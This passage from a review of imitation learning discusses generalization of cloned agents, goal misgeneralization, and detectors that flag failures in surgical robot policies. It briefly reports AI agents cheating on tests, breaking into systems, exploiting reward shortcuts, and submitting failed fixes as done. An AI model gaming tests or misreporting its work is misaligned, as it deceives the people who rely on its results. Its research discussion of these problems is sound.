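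In a new room, the agent finds different things, but the kinds of chores and commands stay the same. Renaming the moves reduced the agent's success to zero, even though it makes the puzzle no harder for a person. Vocabulary also mattered in plan repair, where the largest drops came in two domains described in deliberately obscure words.

The modest drop in plan repair is weaker evidence about imitation than it seems, because the trained agent only chooses which of 21 helper programs to run next, and many of those helpers are language models that do the actual repair. Fixed rules make about a third of the choices. Mangannavar and colleagues note that the agent can learn only the kinds of strategy its teacher used, although it solved more problems than its teacher because it trained only on the teacher's successes.

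Chen and Yuille also tested web agents on Mind2Web, which has separate test sets for new tasks, new websites and new types of website. Averaged across the three sets, the 9-billion-parameter model chose the right step 35.2% of the time before training, 45.6% after cloning and 64.4% with Agentic-DPO. Training on demonstrations evidently helped with tasks and pages that the demonstrations didn't include. But the published average doesn't show whether unfamiliar types of website were harder than unfamiliar tasks. The test also scores each step on a recorded page, so one mistake can't lead to another as it could on a live website.

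Imitation can also weaken an ability the model already had. When Chen and Yuille trained a model to imitate one collection of tool-use examples and tested it on a different benchmark, its score on the "live" part fell from 56.1% to 51.5%. Agentic-DPO raised the original score slightly, to 57.2%. A surgical policy trained from scratch has no earlier skills to lose, or to rely on in situations the demonstrations don't cover.

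None of these tests isolates a task that was never demonstrated, such as a refund request for an agent trained only on purchases. The Sokoban puzzles with a second box come close, but their goal is familiar from training. Mind2Web's new types of website probably include some new goals, but the pages are new too.

### Whether imitation memorizes

In 2025, Chu and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning (RL) and summarized the result as "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes". According to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), they trained a vision-language model on a card game and a street-navigation task. SFT worked well under the training conditions but poorly on variants, while RL improved performance on both. The model still needed some SFT before RL so that it would follow instructions and answer in a usable format.

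Lin and colleagues reproduced the failure of cloned models and looked for its cause. In their Sokoban experiment, the instructions in every training example were to answer "up", "down", "left" or "right". At test time, the instructions were to use numbers, letters or symbols instead, and the model's success rate fell from 98% to zero. The researchers then built a version of the test that displayed the new instructions but accepted only the old words. The same model solved 93% of those puzzles, which showed that it could still play the game but was ignoring the instructions.

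The instructions had been identical in every training example, so using them did not reduce the loss. Early in training, the model mostly followed the new names, but it soon stopped. It had learned to follow varied instructions in pretraining, and narrow imitation overwrote that ability.

Lin and colleagues tried two changes to the demonstrations. One replaced the names of the moves with random words in each example and explained them in the instructions. The other added written reasoning before each answer. With a Qwen model, the success rates were:

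| Training | Familiar puzzles | New names | Second box | Larger grid and second box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 98% | 0% | 35% | 19% |
| Answers, varied names | 91% | 84–92% | 33% | 9% |
| Reasoning | 100% | 22–80% | 57% | 28% |
| Reasoning, varied names | 100% | 97–100% | 58% | 40% |
| Reinforcement learning | 90% | 55–76% | 36% | 10% |

Training on varied names helped the model handle new names but not harder puzzles, for which it needed demonstrations of the reasoning. More varied data helps if it covers the kind of change the agent will encounter. This is also why 500 more recordings on a silicone pad did not help surgical policies on real tissue.

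The Sokoban experiment is a weaker comparison with reinforcement learning than the table suggests. The model was rewarded for choosing the same move as the expert, so it was not learning from the results of its own moves. The reasoning demonstrations came from another model that had been trained by reinforcement learning on the same task. Lin and colleagues also selected the best version of each model by its average score on the tests in the table, which biases all the rates upward.

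The card-game experiment is a better comparison because the reward depended on finding a correct solution. Training on demonstrations with reasoning and varied rules beat reinforcement learning in most variants, for example by 93% to 80% when the Qwen model had to count all face cards as 5. But with a Llama model and five cards instead of four, reinforcement learning succeeded in 37% of games and imitation in 23%. These results show that imitation does not have to lead to memorization, but they don't establish that it generalizes better than reinforcement learning.

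*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that the earlier comparisons used quite different training conditions. For instance, Chu and colleagues trained without long written reasoning, and another group trained only briefly. Many comparisons also measure whether a model keeps its old abilities, which is separate from whether its new ones transfer to other tasks.

Reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee broad transfer either. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained agents in one of five environments and tested them in all five. In the training environment, the average success rate rose by 51 percentage points for a 3-billion-parameter model and 41 points for a 7-billion-parameter one. In the other four environments, the average gain was only about 3 points for each model.

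Some skills did transfer. Training on a question-answering task with a search engine raised the 7-billion-parameter model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 47.1, apparently because the model learned to write better searches. But training in BabyAI, a grid world that lists the available actions at every step, lowered the same model's WebShop score to 10.3. Xi and colleagues found that the model had come to depend on the list, so an agent trained by reinforcement learning can also rely on a feature that was always present in training. They did not train imitation agents for comparison, so their results don't show which method transfers better.

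### Competence with the wrong aim

In 2022, Langosco and colleagues published the classic experiment on goal misgeneralization, the competent pursuit of a wrong goal. They trained an agent to play the video game CoinRun, rewarding it for reaching a coin that was always at the far right end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still avoided obstacles skillfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. "Get the coin" and "go to the end" had earned the same reward in training, so the agent could not learn the difference from the reward.

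That agent learned by reinforcement learning, but demonstrations can leave the same ambiguity, as with the ticket-buying agent that clicks the top ticket instead of the cheapest. Lin and colleagues' more recent fake Sokoban experiment follows a related logic but uses imitation. Under the new instructions, the model could still plan but used the commands incorrectly. It still correctly aimed to push boxes onto targets, so this was not goal misgeneralization in the full sense.

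The endless searching in WebShop is harder to classify. A student that keeps searching instead of buying may have the wrong goal, or it may have the right goal but fail to recognize a suitable item. Success rates do not distinguish the two, because both count as failures.

Scoring the same behavior under a second rule, as Lin and colleagues did, would help distinguish a wrong goal from a loss of skill. For the ticket agent, researchers could sort the list by departure time and count how often the agent buys the cheapest ticket, the top one or neither. Frequent purchases of the top ticket would suggest a wrong goal, while a mixture of unfinished purchases and random choices would suggest a loss of skill.

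### Why incidents with frontier agents are weak evidence

News reports of AI agents that cheat on a test or break into a computer system usually concern the most capable commercial models. Developers train these models on human text and demonstrations, but also by reinforcement learning, which can strengthen a shortcut that earns a reward even if no demonstrator took it. An incident with such an agent therefore doesn't show what imitation alone would have produced.

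The stages of training can also interact. Zeng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train three versions of the Nemotron student on τ²-Bench: the untrained model, the version that had cloned the expert and the version trained on critiques. The cloned version earned more reward than the untrained one on the training tasks but did no better on held-out tasks. The version trained on critiques did about 5 percentage points better than both. Zeng and colleagues suspect that cloning had taught the student habits specific to the training tasks, which reinforcement learning then amplified. If so, the failure to generalize came from combining the two stages.

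A report on a finished agent describes only the model after reinforcement learning, which isn't enough to determine what imitation contributed to an incident. To find that out, researchers would need to test versions of the model from before and after reinforcement learning in the same situation many times.

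## Whether a policy notices that a situation is unfamiliar

Unlike a surgeon who finds confusing anatomy, GR00T-H, the surgical policy trained on Open-H, cannot stop, look again or call a colleague. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the model can neither recognize nor react to a surprise, for example when the patient moves, an instrument fails or tissue tears. Several research groups have built separate programs that monitor a policy and raise an alarm. The best of them catches most dropped needles and poor grasps within a second or two, but it needs a camera close to the instrument, and its limit on false alarms holds only while conditions stay the same.

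### Why a cloned policy keeps moving

A cloned policy produces a movement for any image it receives. If the network has a single output, it calculates a position whether the image shows a gallbladder or the ceiling. If it outputs probabilities, they must add up to 1 across the possible actions, which include "none of these" only if the developers add it.

Adding a stop action would not be enough, because if no demonstrator stopped out of doubt, any probability the policy gives to stopping raises its training loss. The ImitateCholec recordings, for example, never show a person seeing a crossed artery and deciding not to continue.

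The policy's probabilities are also a poor warning sign. A policy that has learned two safe routes around an artery splits its probability between them even though nothing is wrong, and the same policy may give 99% to one action when shown an image unlike any in its training recordings.

### What the detectors measure

Most detectors score how unusual each moment is and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

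Some scores measure distance from the training data. A network first converts each image into a list of numbers, called features. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes two such scores. One method it tests sorts the training features into 64 clusters and measures how far a new image's features lie from the nearest cluster's center. The paper's own method trains a network to turn familiar observations into numbers that follow a bell curve. The score is the squared distance from the curve's center, which tends to be larger for unfamiliar observations. Neither score distinguishes harmless novelty from danger, so a new surgical drape could set off the same alarm as an extra bile duct.

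Other scores measure disagreement among proposed actions. Developers train several copies of a policy from different random starting values and compare their actions, or they draw many actions from one policy. Xu and colleagues tried a version of the second approach, drawing 256 plans at every step and checking whether they fit the previous step's plans. It took 1.45 seconds per step, compared with about 0.04 seconds for their own method, so they left it out of their tests on real robots. Disagreement can also mislead because a policy can look uncertain when two routes are equally good, as Empleo, Kim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing*. Copies trained on the same recordings may also agree on the same wrong action.

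A third approach is to train a network to predict failure directly. *SAFE* (2025) describes a small network that uses a vision-language-action model's internal features to estimate how likely the current run is to fail. It can be applied to new tasks, but training it requires both successful and failed runs, and Open-H contains very few failures.

In *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) train a world model on successful demonstrations, so their method needs no examples of failure. From four recent images and the next four commanded movements, the model estimates what the camera should show afterwards. The score is high if the real image is improbable given that estimate. For example, if the robot commands a lift and the needle stays on the table, each image may look ordinary, but the sequence does not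 fit the command.

### Setting the threshold

Many of these groups set their threshold by conformal calibration. They run the policy until they have N successful runs, note the highest score in each one and sort these from lowest to highest, s₍₁₎ to s₍N₎. The threshold is

λ = s₍ₖ₎, with k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where α is the acceptable chance of a false alarm during a successful run, and the brackets mean rounding up. Huang and colleagues used N = 19 and α = 0.05. That gives k = ⌈20 × 0.95⌉ = 19, so the threshold is the highest of the 19 scores. If a new successful run is like the earlier ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking. It therefore has a 1 in 20 chance of coming top and setting off a false alarm.

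The 5% is an average over all the sets of 19 runs that the researchers might have collected. If their runs all happened to score low, the threshold is too low. The chance that the true false-alarm rate is above 10% is 0.9¹⁹, or about 14%.

False alarms also add up over an operation. If each of the 17 gallbladder tasks has a 5% false-alarm rate and the alarms are independent, 58% of flawless operations (1 − 0.95¹⁷) would have at least one. Keeping the rate for the whole operation to 5% would mean allowing about 0.3% per task, which takes at least 339 successful calibration runs of every task. Developers could instead calibrate on the highest score from each whole operation, but they would need 19 fully successful operations, and the SRT-H trial had eight.

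The guarantee does not cover missed failures, so even a detector that produced random scores would satisfy it. It also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, and under external shift they may not. When Xu and colleagues gave towel-folding and cleaning robots a crumpled towel or one of a new color, thresholds from familiar conditions sometimes flagged nearly every run, including successes. They suggest that some of those successes were slow or jerky enough to warrant an alarm. Their remedy is to recalibrate under the new conditions, but a surgical team can't collect 19 successful operations on one patient's unusual anatomy before the actual operation.

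### Results on general-purpose robots

Xu and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes not flagged. Random guessing gives 50%. Taking the best score in each setting, they reached about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots, though choosing that score afterwards makes these figures somewhat optimistic. They also noticed that their detectors sometimes relied more on simple facts, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the images.

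*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tested the SAFE approach under deliberate changes, including clutter, new objects and different lighting. On a real robot running π0, the original detector had an average F1 score of 0.41 across a range of thresholds. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures detected. Training and calibrating the detector on additional runs with distracting objects and reworded instructions raised the average to 0.54, still below the 0.73 that an alarm that always sounded would have scored.

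F1 does not count successful runs that a detector correctly leaves unflagged, so it overrates the constant alarm, which would be useless in practice. Still, the low score suggests that the detector missed many failures. With another policy, π0-FAST, the improved detector scored 0.81, compared with 0.77 for the constant alarm. Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that detection may still weaken under changes that their extra runs did not include. A surgical version would therefore need runs on crossed arteries and other unusual anatomy.

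### Results on surgical robots

Huang and colleagues carried out the most detailed surgical test. They trained ACT on four tasks: picking up a needle and placing a ring over a post in simulation, and pulling artificial tissue aside and inserting a shunt on a real dVRK. They then scored 320 failed runs and 80 successful ones. The policy had failed on its own in 90 of the failed runs, and the researchers had caused the other 230 failures, for example by opening the gripper or moving the tissue. With a camera mounted near the instrument, the results were:

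| Detector | Failures detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| World model with commanded movements | 95.6% | 2.5% |
| World model without commanded movements | 83.4% | 3.8% |
| Bell-curve distance, adapted from Xu and colleagues | 61.9% | 2.5% |
| Disagreement among three ACT policies | 32.2% | 2.5% |
| General-purpose vision-language model | 17.8% | 16.2% |

The vision-language model, which received written descriptions of the task and its possible failures, did little better than chance. Disagreement among policies detected 19 of 20 dropped needles but only 3 of 40 runs in which simulated blood covered part of the image. The three policies evidently reacted to the blood in much the same way. The world model detected all 40 runs with blood.

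The method detected 88% of the policy's own failures and 99% of those the researchers had caused. The camera made a much bigger difference, as it detected only 46% of failures with a fixed camera that showed the whole workspace. This is a serious limitation for keyhole surgery because, as Sheng and colleagues noted, instruments with attached cameras do not fit through the ports.

On average, the alarm came 0.98 seconds after the failure had begun. The real robot performs ten actions a second, so this delay amounts to about ten more actions. Delays were longest when the needle started in an unfamiliar place (3.4 seconds) and shortest when blood covered the view (0.07 seconds).

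None of the 20 types of failure involved a policy that moved competently towards the wrong anatomy. A world model might well miss that mistake. If the robot closes its scissors on the common bile duct and cuts it cleanly, the image matches what the model predicts after that command. A distance score might detect the unusual layout if the features represent it.

Empleo and colleagues tested a detector that measures disagreement among diffusion policies in simulated suturing. When the needle fell at step 8, the detector reacted at step 30, perhaps because the gripper and the pad hid most of the needle. They calculated this delay from the highest uncertainty across 12 runs, so the delay in a typical run could be longer. The detector reacted strongly to a badly placed camera but often did not react when the suture pad moved to another position within the range of the training data, a change the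 policy could usually handle.

Thompson, Koe and colleagues (2025), in *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification*, let a person take over from a policy that pulls tissue into a desired shape. Five copies of the network predicted each movement, and the system signalled for help if their disagreement did not fall enough after the first step. The policy learned from random movements in simulation, not from human demonstrations, so the result is better evidence about the detector than about imitation learning.

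In 40 trials on chicken and beef, many of them deliberately difficult, the policy alone would have failed 21 times. The detector flagged 19 of these failures, along with 4 of the 19 trials that would have succeeded. With a person finishing the flagged trials, the failure rate fell from 52.5% to 5%. Much of that improvement came from human work, since a person took over in 23 of the 40 trials. A better measure of the detector is the robot's success rate in the 17 trials it did alone, which was 15 out of 17.

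The threshold set on chicken also worked on beef, but in a two-armed task it led to seven requests for help in ten trials when only one was necessary.

### Language-model agents that could ask

Unlike a surgical policy that outputs only instrument movements, a language-model agent can ask a question or say that it cannot do the task. Cloning may make the agent less likely to do either if the demonstrations never show an expert giving up. The cloned coding agents usually submitted a fix even when they had failed, and the cloned shopping agents often searched without ever stopping. Neither benchmark rewarded an agent for asking for help, so these results do not show whether the agents could have recognized a task beyond their ability.

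The detection methods also apply to text. Rajaprakash and colleagues note that researchers look for unreliable answers by sampling several and checking whether they differ in meaning. Xu and colleagues describe work by Ren and colleagues in which a language model plans a robot's actions. Conformal calibration determines which of the model's proposed actions remain plausible, and the robot asks a person if the choice is ambiguous.

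This suits a ticket agent told to book "the morning train" when there are two. It works less well for a refund request if the agent has learned only to buy. All its proposals might then be steps towards a purchase, and if one clearly stood out, the agent would carry it out without asking. A test of this would mix possible requests with impossible ones and count how often the agent asks, stops or buys something anyway, both before and after cloning.

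### Handing over and holding still

After an alarm, the surgeon has to see what is wrong and take the controls. Neither Thompson and colleagues nor Empleo and colleagues measured how long this takes, and Empleo and colleagues let the policy continue after each alarm to see what it would do. The recorded gallbladder tasks last four seconds on average, so if a surgeon needed five seconds to take over, a robot that kept moving could complete a cut before the surgeon had control. The robot would have to stop before handing over.

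Alternatively, the surgeon can decide when to step in, as in the rabbit operations. Thompson and colleagues object that the surgeon must then watch constantly and correctly guess the robot's next movement. But frequent requests for help can also do harm. In their analysis, the harm from a false alarm is proportional to the chance that the distraction causes a failure elsewhere.

Stopping the robot is simple on a laboratory bench, where nothing else moves. In a living patient, an instrument that stays rigid while holding tissue may pull on it each time the patient breathes. Letting go could drop the tissue onto a needle or release pressure on a bleeding vessel. The safest response depends on the stage of the operation, which the rabbit-surgery system could not reliably recognize on its own.

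Empleo and colleagues propose a filter that limits the damage even if an unfamiliar situation goes undetected. It changes any command that would carry the instrument tip outside an egg-shaped region around the wound, so a bad prediction can't pull the needle violently through the tissue. They demonstrated it on a recorded path because their simulator could not run it live. Someone also has to define the region by hand, and a fixed region would not follow moving tissue.

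### Searching for a way back

A robot could also try to recover by itself. SRT-H's corrective instructions do this by drawing on recorded recoveries. Jain, Mohta and colleagues (2025), in *A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR*, developed a method, SAILOR, that needs no recovery demonstrations. At each moment it works as follows:

1. A cloned diffusion policy proposes the next eight actions.
2. A planner generates 256 random corrections to that proposal.
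3. A world model predicts where each corrected plan would lead.
4. A second network scores the predicted states by how much they resemble the expert's, and a third estimates what would follow.
5. The planner generates new corrections around the best ones. After six rounds, the robot executes the first action of the resulting plan and starts again.

In 12 simulated tasks, SAILOR outperformed diffusion policies trained on the same demonstrations. For three of the tasks, Jain and colleagues gave the diffusion policy up to 200 demonstrations, five to ten times as many as SAILOR had. Its performance levelled off after about 100 demonstrations and never matched SAILOR's. This supports the theoretical point that giving a policy more demonstrations of good performance is a poor substitute for giving it experience of its own mistakes.

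SAILOR gets that experience from 100,000 to 500,000 steps of practice, so it is no longer plain imitation, even though its only measure of success comes from the demonstrations. At ten steps a second, a surgical robot would have to practice for 3 to 14 hours without a break, making mistakes throughout, which is feasible on a phantom but not in a patient.

The tests also used the same kinds of scene as the demonstrations, so they concern policy-induced shift. Under external shift, a score for resemblance to the expert could be higher for the wrong action. If every recorded operation ends with all the dissected tubes clipped and cut, the planner may favor doing the same in a patient with an extra duct that has to stay intact.

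A surgical version would also need a world model that predicts tissue well. Nelson and colleagues trained a world model on recordings from nine kinds of robot. It generates video from a starting image and a series of movement commands. Over 72 frames, its errors were larger for tissue than for benchtop scenes, so a planner that used it to choose recovery movements during surgery would be relying on its less accurate predictions.
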